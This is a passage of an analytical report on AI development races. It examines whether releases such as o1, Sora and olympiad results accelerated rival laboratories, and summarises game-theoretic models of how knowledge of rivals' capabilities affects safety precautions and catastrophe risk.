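OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. Four competitors released reasoning models within the next 98 days.

| Developer | Reasoning models | Days after o1-preview | Earlier related work | What the developer has said | Best reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | k0-math, 16 November 2024; Kimi k1.5, 20 January 2025 | 65 and 130 | Private experiments with long reasoning | A researcher says o1 changed the company's priorities | Demonstration effect |
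| DeepSeek | R1-Lite-Preview, 20 November 2024; R1, 20 January 2025 | 69 and 130 | A mathematics model trained with the same reinforcement learning procedure, February 2024 | Credits o1 with being first to gain from longer reasoning | Parallel work on the method; cannot tell on timing |
| Alibaba | QwQ-32B-Preview, 28 November 2024 | 77 | A mathematics model trained with reinforcement learning, August 2024 | Little about how the project began | Cannot tell |
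| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, 19 December 2024 | 98 | Research on test-time compute, August 2024 | Describes it as Gemini 2.0 Flash trained to use written thoughts | Parallel work, perhaps hurried |

If five laboratories finish at random times within some period, the first and last will on average be two-thirds of that period apart. A 98-day spread therefore corresponds to a period of 147 days. Five independent research programmes would be unlikely to mature within about five months unless something had synchronised them.

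That something could have been o1, but it could also have been rumours about Strawberry or published research that every laboratory had read. The calculation also exaggerates the clustering because it includes only the quickest followers. Anthropic and xAI released their first reasoning models in February 2025, five months after o1-preview.

The strongest evidence that o1 changed a competitor's plans comes from Moonshot. Flood Sung, a researcher there, wrote on the Chinese website Zhihu in January 2025 that the company had known for more than a year that long chains of reasoning worked. It had put other things first because long answers were expensive to generate, and it changed course after seeing o1. LongPort reported that Moonshot's k1.5 model was its third major reasoning upgrade in three months, which fits with the work having suddenly become urgent. Sung's post is one employee's recollection,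 but he had little reason to credit a competitor.

Moonshot seems to have doubted whether long reasoning was worth the money more than whether it was possible. OpenAI's results showed how much the extra computation could improve accuracy.

DeepSeek is harder to classify. It released R1-Lite-Preview ten weeks after OpenAI launched o1-preview, and *Reasoning Revealed*, from DeepLearning.AI, described the two models as comparable. DeepSeek had published its reinforcement learning procedure seven months before o1, so it didn't need OpenAI to suggest that part. Mark Chen of OpenAI wrote in January 2025 that DeepSeek had "independently found some of the core ideas" behind o1. But Chen was describing the method, and DeepSeek could have found it independently and still worked faster because of o1.

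DeepSeek may also have learned from OpenAI's outputs, which would be distillation instead of a demonstration effect. DeepSeek has said that the web pages it used to train V3 could have included text from OpenAI's models, but that it didn't include such text intentionally, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the machine learning engineer Lewis Tunstall says he can't completely rule out that DeepSeek trained R1 on OpenAI examples. But other labs' attempts to replicate R1 suggest to him that DeepSeek's method probably works without those examples.

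A high benchmark score is poor evidence that a follower discovered the method independently. In late 2024, academic researchers showed that fine-tuning an existing model on tens of thousands of long solutions distilled from o1 was enough to beat o1-preview on the AIME.

DeepSeek and Moonshot, both followers of o1, provide one good example of parallel discovery with each other. They published R1 and k1.5 on the same day, so neither could have copied the other's paper. Both had dropped tree search and step-by-step rewards in favour of simpler reinforcement learning, and Moonshot reported 77.5% on the AIME, about two points below R1. But both labs had seen o1, so the example doesn't show that either would have released its model in January 2025 without it.

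Alibaba released QwQ 77 days after o1. That was long enough to build it in response, because Alibaba already had a suitable pretrained model and experience with reinforcement learning. But QwQ was also a natural next step for a team that had released a mathematics model in August, so Alibaba may have been building it anyway. Alibaba has published too little about QwQ's origins to decide between these explanations.

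The evidence for parallel work is stronger at Google. Its researchers introduced chain-of-thought prompting in 2022, and in August 2024 some of them published a study with the University of California, Berkeley, on how best to spend test-time compute. Three weeks after o1's launch, Bloomberg reported that several Google teams had been making progress on reasoning software in recent months. Google labelled its December model experimental, so o1 may have prompted the company to release a preview before finishing the model.

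### The followers of Sora

Sora is a cleaner case than o1 in one respect. OpenAI announced it on 15 February 2024 but did not open it to the public until 9 December, so until then competitors couldn't train their models on large numbers of its outputs, as they might have done with o1's.

| Developer | Video model and first announcement in 2024 | Days after Sora | Earlier related work | What the developer has said | Best reading |
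|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPC-AI Tech | Open-Sora, 18 March | 32 | Software for training large models | Presented it as an open reproduction of Sora | Demonstration effect |
| Shengshu Technology and Tsinghua University | Vidu, 27 April | 72 | A diffusion model built on a transformer, September 2022 | Sora matched its existing route and strengthened its resolve | Parallel work with some encouragement |
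| Google | Veo, 14 May | 89 | Several video models from 2022 onwards | Credits its own earlier models | Parallel work |
| Kuaishou | Kling, 6 June | 112 | A tool for animating still images, December 2023 | Uses a technical route similar to Sora's | Probably a demonstration effect |
| Runway | Gen-3 Alpha, 17 June | 123 | Gen-1 and Gen-2, 2023 | Describes it as the first of a new series | Mostly parallel work |

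Open-Sora began because of Sora, as its name suggests. Its developers released code and weights after about a month, but their first clips were only a few seconds long and much worse than OpenAI's. Sora's demonstration had prompted the project without providing the data and computing power needed to match it.

Vidu's researchers had put a transformer inside a diffusion model before the diffusion transformer paper that OpenAI cited for Sora came out. At Vidu's launch, its chief scientist, Zhu Jun, said that Sora had turned out to closely match his team's technical approach and had made the team more determined to continue. Sora may have kept the team from growing pessimistic, as in Malueg and Tsutsui's model. Zhu had a reason to present the team as more than an imitator, but the team's 2022 paper supports his account.

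Google had even less to learn from Sora about the architecture. In December 2023, its researchers and Stanford University had published a model that generated video with a diffusion transformer, and in January 2024 they presented another video model, Lumiere. Google announced Veo at the developer conference it holds every May, so Sora probably didn't determine the date. But Sora may have affected how much computing power Google gave the project in the three months before the announcement.

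Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, said on its product page that its video model Kling used an approach similar to Sora's. The company already had a huge collection of videos and some relevant research, so it fits the description of a capable laboratory that needed a reason to invest. But the similarity doesn't show when work on Kling started, because other published research pointed to the same approach.

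Kuaishou started letting people in China try Kling in June, six months before OpenAI opened Sora to the public. A follower can reach the market first if the pioneer announces a capability long before it has a product. OpenAI may have held Sora back because it was short of computing power or still working on safeguards, but its early announcement gave competitors ten months to respond.

### Gold at the 2025 mathematical olympiad

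The International Mathematical Olympiad is the main world competition for school students. Contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems, and in July 2025 they needed 35 points out of 42 for a gold medal. OpenAI announced on 19 July that an experimental model had scored 35. Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later for an advanced version of its Gemini Deep Think model. Both models solved five of the six problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language.

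Nobody could have built such a system in two days. DeepMind's Demis Hassabis also said that his company had not announced its result on 18 July because the organisers had asked laboratories to wait. If so, DeepMind had its result before OpenAI announced anything. The startup Harmonic announced a gold-medal score a week later, with proofs that a computer could check.

The gold-medal announcements of July 2025 are about as clear a case of parallel discovery as there is in AI. They are strong evidence that neither OpenAI nor DeepMind was reacting to the other's gold-medal result, but they don't show that the two research programmes were independent. The companies had been learning from each other for at least a year. In July 2024 DeepMind showed that its AI could reach the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, one point short of gold, and two months later OpenAI launched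 o1. According to a Sequoia Capital interview, three people at OpenAI did most of the final work towards gold in about two months, and a project that short could easily have been a response to an earlier demonstration.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

In September 2026 OpenAI reacted to a rumour within hours, and the dispute that followed left the order of events unusually well documented. The case concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1m, asks whether these equations can "blow up", meaning that a smoothly moving fluid reaches infinite speed. Mathematicians working on this problem often also work on the simpler Euler equations, which leave out friction.

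Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on blowup with Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee. The collaboration was personal, and they used AI models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. In August they proved that the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth outside force.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 August | Buckmaster and Alpöge obtain their Euler result |
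| 22 August | They finish checking it in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs |
| 28 August | OpenAI starts training a new internal model |
| 1 September | OpenAI hears that somebody has solved two Millennium problems and starts its own attempt |
| 5 September | OpenAI's agents find a Navier–Stokes blowup, also with a smooth outside force |
| 6 September | OpenAI speaks to Buckmaster |
| 7 September | Buckmaster and Alpöge publish |
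| 8 September | OpenAI publishes |

OpenAI openly describes a demonstration effect on its own project. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), it writes that it launched the effort because of the rumours and the new model's much better performance. Sam Altman wrote, "We were curious if ours could do it too", as quoted in Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*. The first agents were running the same day and found the proof about 88 hours later.

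The rumour was also wrong. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that Buckmaster and Alpöge hadn't solved a Millennium problem, though they had an unverified proof for a somewhat easier version of Navier–Stokes. OpenAI acted on a belief that the problem was solvable. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads the company's mathematics research, put the cost of the computation at several million dollars. That is a small amount for a company of OpenAI's size to spend on a famous problem, so even an unreliable rumour could have raised the estimated chance of success enough to justify it.

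Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the same method only after hearing of the pair's unpublished work. The method, known as the smooth-force approach, came from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, and Buckmaster says almost nobody else he knew of was using it. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports Bubeck as saying that OpenAI solved the Euler problem by totally different means. The magazine adds that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof did follow a method similar to the pair's.

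OpenAI could have found this route without a tip. The official statement of the prize problem has four versions, two of which allow a smooth outside force. OpenAI says it assigned separate groups of agents to the versions seeking a proof and those seeking a disproof. The agents could also search a saved copy of the internet, and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published their approach. OpenAI's agents first solved the Euler problem without an outside force, which differs from what Buckmaster and Alpöge had done.

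The content of the rumour would help to settle the question, but accounts conflict. eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week* (2026) collects posts by Elliot Glazer, a mathematician at Epoch AI who tried to trace the rumour. Glazer heard that in the original version, Anthropic's Claude had proved Navier–Stokes "true", meaning that the equations never blow up. Anyone who relied on that version would have looked for the wrong answer. But the economist Kevin Bryan wrote that OpenAI had its models pursue a path partly because of rumours about a strategy that might work. If Bryan is right, OpenAI received information about the method as well as a reason to try.

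Buckmaster had been putting the pair's drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on them. He says he got no answer and stresses that he doesn't know whether it did. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. It first said it couldn't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. It later called it "impossible" for Buckmaster's prompts over the previous two months to have influenced the system, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*. Those two months include the August breakthrough but not the earlier drafts from the project, which had lasted about a year.

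So by OpenAI's account, the decision to start was a demonstration effect, but the public evidence can't show whether OpenAI found the method independently. There was also genuine parallel work that week. Anima Anandkumar of the California Institute of Technology and two colleagues announced a different Euler result within three hours of Buckmaster's, after working on the problem for much of the year. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that they still had to prove part of it rigorously.

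The speed of OpenAI's response makes the follower lag much harder to interpret. A company with a general enough model can set it to work on a new problem the day it hears of someone else's progress. Tao warned that "even the rumor" of such work can now set off a huge AI effort, and that researchers may therefore stop sharing promising ideas. The new model itself can't have been a response to the rumour, because OpenAI had begun training it four days earlier.

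### How large an effect these cases allow

Parallel work also limits how large a demonstration effect can be. Suppose a launch prompts a laboratory to start building its own version, which takes R months. Without that launch, the laboratory would have responded to the next public demonstration, D months later, and finished after D + R months at the latest. The first launch therefore brought the laboratory's version forward by at most D months, however long the work took.

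At the 2025 olympiad, D was two days. If OpenAI had said nothing, every other laboratory would have learned much the same thing from DeepMind's announcement on 21 July. For Sora, the limit is about three months if Google would have shown Veo in May anyway. The limit for o1 is less certain, because OpenAI's launch may have sped up every competitor that could have been next. If Google would have needed 196 days without o1, twice as long as it took, the limit is a little over six months.

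The same reasoning applies to the Navier–Stokes rumour. Buckmaster and Alpöge had planned to spend weeks improving their papers before publishing them. OpenAI would then have learned about the approach anyway, so the rumour probably brought its attempt forward by weeks. The pair's work as a whole could have had a larger effect. Alex Gerko, who funds a prize for AI mathematics, argued that the same result was a few months away on an ordinary budget.

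These limits apply only if the next demonstration is public and as persuasive as the first. Gopher couldn't have taken GPT-3's place in showing others what was possible while DeepMind kept it unpublished. Meta's BlenderBot 3 was public before ChatGPT but revealed little demand. A launch that reveals demand may therefore have a larger effect than one that reveals feasibility, even if several competitors already have the technology.

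The evidence from o1 and Sora is consistent with a speedup of zero to about six months for well-equipped laboratories. Google was probably near the bottom of that range and Moonshot nearer the top. Cottier's best guess of six months for GPT-3 fits this range, though he used a different method and gave a much wider interval. A speedup of more than a year would require that no other laboratory was close to a convincing demonstration of its own, which doesn't seem to have been true of reasoning models or video. Internal records of when Google, DeepSeek and Kuaishou assigned people and chips to these projects would narrow the range far more than further comparisons of release dates.

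## What knowing a rival's capability does to safety: the basic race model

A launch can make the companies in a race less careful, whether or not it makes them much faster. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, Future of Humanity Institute technical report, 2013; published in *AI & Society*, 2016) presents a simple model of how this could happen. In the model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The most surprising result is that the race can get more dangerous when the teams know more about how capable they are.

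### How the model works

Each team draws a random level of AI-building capability and then chooses a safety level. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's safety level is also the probability that this AI works as intended. If it doesn't, the resulting disaster is equally bad for every team.

| Symbol | Meaning | Range |
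|---|---|---|
| n | Number of teams | 2 or more |
| c | A team's capability (not a cost, as in the investment formula) | 0 to µ, with every value equally likely |
| µ | The highest possible capability | Above 0 |
| s | A team's safety level | 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety) |
| e | Enmity, or how much a team minds losing to another | 0 to 1 |
| Δ | The lead of the most capable team over the next | 0 to µ |

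A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who builds the AI, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The size of µ determines how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. A team can gain at most 1 point by dropping all its precautions. That point is enough to put the weakest team ahead of a careful stronger one if capabilities range only from 0 to 0.2, but it rarely changes the winner if they range from 0 to 10.

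Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own safety level.

### Two teams that know each other's capabilities

Suppose there are two teams, the leader is ahead by Δ, and both know it. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can overtake only by going below s − Δ. It would then win, with a payoff of just under s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets 1 − e whenever the leader's AI works, which is worth (1 − e)s on average. Overtaking pays if

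s − Δ > (1 − e)s

which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader therefore can't be safer than Δ/e without giving the follower a reason to overtake. It has no reason to be less safe than that either, so it chooses exactly Δ/e, or total safety if its lead is at least as large as e.

With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity (e = 1), the leader's safety level is 0.3 ÷ 1 = 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If the leader had chosen 0.5 instead, the follower could have won with a safety level just under 0.2. The follower would accept that nearly 20% chance of success because at full enmity it gets nothing from the leader's success. In equilibrium, the follower drops all its precautions and just fails to catch up, so the leader wins.

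If enmity is only 0.5, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. If enmity is 0.3 or less, the leader can be completely safe. For a given enmity, only the gap between the teams' capabilities matters, so teams with capabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 are in as much danger as teams with 0.2 and 0.1.

### Why knowledge raises the risk

Armstrong and colleagues compare this case with two others. In one, each team knows only its own capability. In the other, nobody knows anybody's capability, including their own. The safety levels are as follows, with a maximum of 1:

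| What the teams know | Safety level |
|---|---|
| Nothing | µ/(en), for every team |
| Their own capability | c/(en − e + 1), for a team with capability c |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/e, for the winner |

Suppose two teams are at full enmity with µ = 1. If they know nothing about capabilities, each chooses a safety level of 0.5 and wins half the time, for an average payoff of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A team that cut its safety level to 0.4 would win about 60% of races, but its payoff would fall to about 0.24. It would win a few more close races but take extra risk in all the races it would have won anyway. Both teams therefore stay at 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

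If each team learns only its own capability, it sets its safety level at half that capability. A team with a capability of 0.2 chooses 0.1, because it rarely wins and has little to lose by being reckless. Even a team with the highest capability chooses only 0.5, the same as when it knew nothing. The winner is usually the stronger team, with an average capability of two-thirds, so its average safety level is one-third and the chance of disaster is 67%.

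If the teams know both capabilities, the chance of disaster varies much more from race to race. It is 90% with capabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, but 30% with 0.9 and 0.2. The chance is lower than if the teams had known nothing only when the lead exceeds 0.5, which happens in a quarter of races. The average lead is one-third, so the average chance of disaster is again 67%.

The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster for other cases:

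| Teams | Enmity | µ | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Ignorance is the safest condition in every row, but more knowledge does not always increase the risk. With two teams, enmity of 0.5 and µ = 1, the risk is 56% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when everyone's capability is revealed. The paper's abstract therefore overstates the result when it says that danger grows the more teams know about each other's capabilities and their own. The discussion section acknowledges that openness can be safer than private knowledge when both enmity and µ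 are low.

Openness is clearly worse when capability matters a lot. At full enmity with two teams and µ = 10, the chance of disaster is about 10% if the teams know both capabilities and about 1% if each knows only its own. With private knowledge, only a weak team takes risks, and it wins only if its rival is weak too. With public knowledge, two strong teams also take risks if their capabilities are close.

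**More teams.** Going from two teams to five raises the risk in nearly every case, partly because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and µ is large. At an enmity of 0.5 and µ = 5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and about 1% with five, because it is unlikely that all five are weak.

In this model, reducing enmity never makes the race more dangerous and usually makes it safer. To reduce it, Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims and merging projects, which would also reduce the number of teams. They also note that hiding capabilities may help when enmity is high, but can hinder the trust that would lower it.

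### When luck can decide the race

In the Armstrong model the highest score always wins, so a tiny advantage is worth a lot of risk. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax this assumption. They model two states racing for a powerful military technology, with capability, safety and enmity defined as before. A state whose score (capability minus safety) is k₁ beats one whose score is k₂ with probability

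1 / (1 + exp[−m(k₁ − k₂)])

where exp is the exponential function and m is the race's decisiveness. At m = 0, each state has an even chance whatever it does. A state that is ahead by 0.1 wins 52% of the time at m = 1, 65% at m = 6 and 99% at m = 50. As m grows without limit, this becomes the Armstrong model.

Luck reduces the incentive to cut corners on safety. If two equally capable states know each other's capabilities and enmity is at its maximum, the equations give both a safety level of 2/m, or total safety if m is 2 or less. That level is 0.5 at m = 4 and 0.2 at m = 10. In the Armstrong model, two such states would take no precautions.

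Revealing capabilities now has two opposing effects. States that learn they are close in capability take more risks, because a little extra speed may decide the race, while states that learn they are far apart compete less. At m = 10 and full enmity, for example, two equally capable states have an 80% chance of disaster. If one is ahead by 0.7, its lead lets it choose a safety level of about 0.65. The other chooses about 0.12 but wins only 15% of the time, and the chance of disaster falls to 43%.

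Which effect is larger depends mainly on decisiveness, m. In the paper's main example, µ is 1.44 and enmity is 0.9. The race is safer when the states know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own if m is below 6, and more dangerous if m is above 6. The extra danger from openness fades again at the extreme, since the Armstrong formulas give about 49% either way when luck plays no part. As in the earlier model, states that don't even know their own capability are at least as safe as states that know only their own.

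Openness helps at lower decisiveness because close rivals that can see each other restore their precautions sooner than a weak state that knows only its own capability. The close rivals take risks because they expect a small cut in safety to change the result, and that reason quickly disappears when luck matters more. The weak state expects to be well behind, so a little more luck changes its prospects less.

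Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that states should reveal capabilities in the early stages of a technology, when nobody knows how far extra effort will get them. They think keeping capabilities private is safer in the final stages or in a well-established field. They recommend technology sharing or other transfers to persuade weak competitors not to race, and warn that hype about rapid progress can create risk by making a race look more decisive than it is. In a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager call their conclusions tentative and caution against relying too heavily on any single model, including theirs.

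Another version of the model drops the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's safety level also counts, each state bears less of the consequences of its own carelessness and takes fewer precautions. For states that know nothing about capabilities and are at full enmity, the safety level is proportional to the winner's share of responsibility, so it halves if winner and loser matter equally. This version is probably closer than the original to the situation of AI companies, because several of them test and sell powerful models at the same time.

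### Evidence from history and an experiment

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with historical cases. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the United States learned that it had a close rival and revived a delayed satellite programme, launching its own satellite four months later. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret and avoided a race, despite having many enemies. They treat the missile gap as a case of private capabilities, and argue that reliable information from the Soviet Union might have prevented the American build-up.

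These cases fit the model fairly well, but the paper chose them as illustrations. They are also mostly about speed, and a government that builds more missiles isn't necessarily building them less safely. The missile gap wasn't simply a case of secrecy either, because Khrushchev's boasts also played a part.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested the trade-off between speed and safety. They matched participants in pairs for a game of at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of ending the game. In every round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned them more immediately. Unsafe choices also raised the player's risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending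 on the group.

Whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90% made no significant difference to how careful players were, although the researchers had expected more care at 90%. Players' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either. The most consistent predictor of an unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made one. Players who were behind also tended to choose unsafe development more often than players who were ahead.

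The finding about position is less secure. The researchers looked for it only after their original hypotheses had failed, and its statistical significance depended on whether they accounted for each player's first move. The setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas the disaster in the two models is shared. Players who were far behind couldn't leave the race. The experiment therefore somewhat supports the idea that followers who stay in a race cut corners, but it can't show whether a wide gap would have led them to give up.

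### Adding the news that something is possible

Both models are about knowing a rival's position. In both models, every competitor already believes the technology can be built and has joined the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they take entry and budgets as given. But an AI launch can also show that a capability is achievable (the encouraging effect in Choi's model), which can bring in competitors that had stayed out.

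An invented example shows how much this can matter. Two teams at full enmity have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.1, with µ = 1. A third team has a capability of 0.6 but isn't racing, because it thinks such an AI is impossible.

| Situation | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| The two racing teams know only their own capabilities | 0.8 ÷ 2 = 0.4 | 60% |
| They learn each other's capabilities | 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 | 30% |
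| The leader's demonstration also brings in the third team | 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 | 80% |

The demonstration would halve the risk if it only revealed the teams' positions. But it also persuades the third team to enter, which makes the race more dangerous than it was at the start. If the third team's capability had been below 0.1, its entry would have changed nothing, because the leader worries only about its closest competitor. Evidence of feasibility therefore does the most damage when a strong laboratory has been holding back because it doubted that success was possible.

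In the extreme case, only the leader thinks the technology is possible. Nobody is then racing the leader, so it can be as careful as it likes until it gives the secret away. Some of the atomic scientists hoped to preserve a similar situation when they argued against ever setting off the bomb.

Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir, in *Designing Dynamic Contests*, model a race that combines uncertain feasibility with knowledge of position, though without safety. Two competitors have to complete two stages to win a prize, and they don't know whether the first stage is possible. If one completes it, the other learns that it can be done but also that it is behind. The leader carries on if the prize is at least k/b, where k is the cost of a year's work and b is the average number of times a year that full effort would complete the second stage. The follower stays only if the prize is at least

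(k/b) × [1 + (2b + r)/a]

where a is the same rate for the first stage and r is the yearly discount rate.

Suppose a year's work costs $1bn, the first stage takes a year on average, the second takes two years, and r is 10%. The leader needs a prize of at least $2bn to continue, and the follower needs at least $4.2bn. The follower therefore drops out when it sees that it is behind if the prize is $3bn, but races to the end if the prize is $6bn. A firm that had given the first stage only a 20% chance of being possible wouldn't have started work even for $6bn. In a valuable market, the launch brings this firm into the race, and the safety models then apply to a race with one more team.

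A demonstration could also make existing competitors less careful. Armstrong and colleagues argued in 2013 that AI developers were close to the case in which teams know nothing. Organisations knew their resources, but not how hard AI was or which routes were likely to lead to it, so in effect they didn't know their own capability. A launch that reveals a working route reduces that ignorance. In the example with two teams, full enmity and µ = 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% when each team learns its own capability.

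Route information could also make the race more decisive. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from a pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much extra effort would achieve. By 1942 the Americans could forecast the remaining work well, and their spending rose sharply. If a launch shows AI laboratories that more of a certain kind of training reliably improves results, they have more to gain from moving people and computing power away from safety.

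A launch may also make the prize look closer. In *To regulate or not* (2019), Han, Pereira and colleagues simulated races in which players earn a small benefit at each step and a large prize at the end. Unsafe players moved 1.5 times as fast as safe ones but risked a setback that would make them lose everything. With a 60% risk, unsafe players took over the population if the prize was near, and safe players took over if it was very far away. In a short race, everyone would be better off playing safe if the risk exceeds 33%, but competition favours safe play only above 78%. When the risk is between those figures, a company that thinks the prize has come closer is likely to take risks that leave everyone worse off.

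### Entry and the size of the market

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how the number of competitors affects safety. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and safety, which lowers the risk of an existential catastrophe, or "doom". If more firms share the same total resources, together they devote more to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

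The model also has a critical market size, below which firms expect to gain from building the AI. Above it, they expect building the AI to do them more harm than good, but they race anyway. Dziuda explained in an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so the firm "may as well participate" and hope to win. This could help explain why some company leaders warn of disaster while investing billions in the technology that might cause it.

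Extra money affects safety differently on either side of that point. More resources for each firm always make the AI arrive sooner. With few firms, some of the money can go into safety, and the risk of catastrophe when the AI arrives may fall. In a crowded market the effect on risk reverses. ChatGPT's launch brought both more competitors and more capital into AI, so in this model its effect on safety depends on how crowded the market had become. The result about more firms sharing a fixed pool of resources doesn't settle this, because the launch made the pool much larger.

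Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that committing to go more slowly can help in some circumstances, because if a firm can convince its rivals that it will invest more in safety, they should slow down as well. Gan is less optimistic about one company acting alone in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). In Gan's model, rivals only partly match its slowdown, and a common rule for all laboratories achieves far more. Three racing laboratories get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule they take 69 months, and the chance falls to about 4%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and don't estimate the real risk.

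Gan also finds that more laboratories make each one race harder, but that complete openness would remove the incentive to race. If every laboratory published all its capability research at once, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would have agreed on. Gan notes that real releases fall well short of this, because they come late and laboratories keep some research private. A demonstration with no published method is even further from complete openness, because it shows rivals that another laboratory is ahead without sharing the research that put it there.

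## Hidden progress, slow detection and the chance of a joint pause

In the basic race model of Armstrong and colleagues, each team sets its safety level once and can't respond to what another team does. Real laboratories keep making decisions and can base them on what they see their competitors doing. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Demis Hassabis as saying that he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. A laboratory can pause on those terms only if it can find out whether the others have stopped, which gives information a second role that a single-decision model leaves out.

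### A race in which firms can see each other

*Racing to Ruin* models two firms that improve their technology at the same speed and each choose when to stop for good. After stopping, a firm still earns money from what it has built, but earns less as its rival pulls ahead. The risk of disaster depends on whichever firm's technology is more advanced, and disappears only when both firms have stopped. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

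While the risk of disaster is low, each firm wants to keep advancing regardless of what its rival does. Once the risk is high enough, each would stop if the other did too. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each firm can immediately see when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain ceiling. At that ceiling, even if its rival stands still, a firm that advanced a little further would raise its profits by a percentage no greater than the added risk of disaster. Each firm can stop there without fear of being overtaken, because its rival will see that it has stopped and have no reason to continue.

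In one of the paper's examples, firms get a larger share of the market if their technology is better, and the ceiling is

T = (1/k) × ln[(v + z/2) / h₀]

where T is the time spent racing, v is the rate at which better technology raises the value of the market, and z measures how strongly a firm's share depends on its lead. The yearly hazard (the rate at which disasters occur) starts at h₀ and grows at rate k.

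With v = 0.3, h₀ = 0.2, k = 0.4 and time in years, the ceiling is 1.0 years if a lead doesn't affect market share (z = 0), and the chance of disaster by then is 22%. If z = 1, the ceiling is 3.5 years and the chance of disaster by then is 78%. So even perfect visibility can allow a very dangerous race if being ahead is valuable.

### When news of a stop arrives late

Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay. During the delay, the firm that stopped loses ground, and the danger continues because its rival is still advancing. A firm that has heard nothing can't tell whether its rival has stopped.

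To isolate the effect of the delay, they use an example in which the hazard, h, is constant and already high enough that both firms would rather stop together at once. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, its rival's progress lowers them at rate β, and the firm discounts future profits at rate r. Endless racing can sustain itself if the detection rate, which is 1 divided by the average delay, is below

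rα / (h − α + β)

With the paper's values of α = 0.5, β = 0.25, r = 0.1 and h = 1, this is 1/15. If time is again in years, the firms can end up racing forever when the average delay is longer than 15 years, because neither gains by stopping first against a rival that will race until it hears the news. Both firms could still stop, but neither can bring that about alone.

The limit is as long as 15 years because, in this example, racing forever is worth only about 1.2 years of current profits to each firm, while stopping together is worth 10 years. At the limit, a firm is just willing to stop first even though there is a 94% chance of disaster before its rival notices.

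If detection is faster than the limit, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium of this example, but each would prefer to stop second. With an average detection delay of 0.1 years, or about five weeks, stopping second instead of first is worth about 0.6 years of profits. But while both keep racing, each firm loses value at a rate of 7.5 years of profits per year, so holding out for much more than a month on average isn't worthwhile. The expected overshoot beyond the ceiling is therefore of the same order as the delay. With a delay of several years, the firms would still stop eventually, but disaster would probably come first.

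### Why faster detection can make things worse

So far, each firm has known that the other is willing to stop under the right conditions. Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival will race to the end whatever happens. To end the race now, either one firm stops first and hopes its rival notices and follows, or both stop on an agreed date without waiting for proof.

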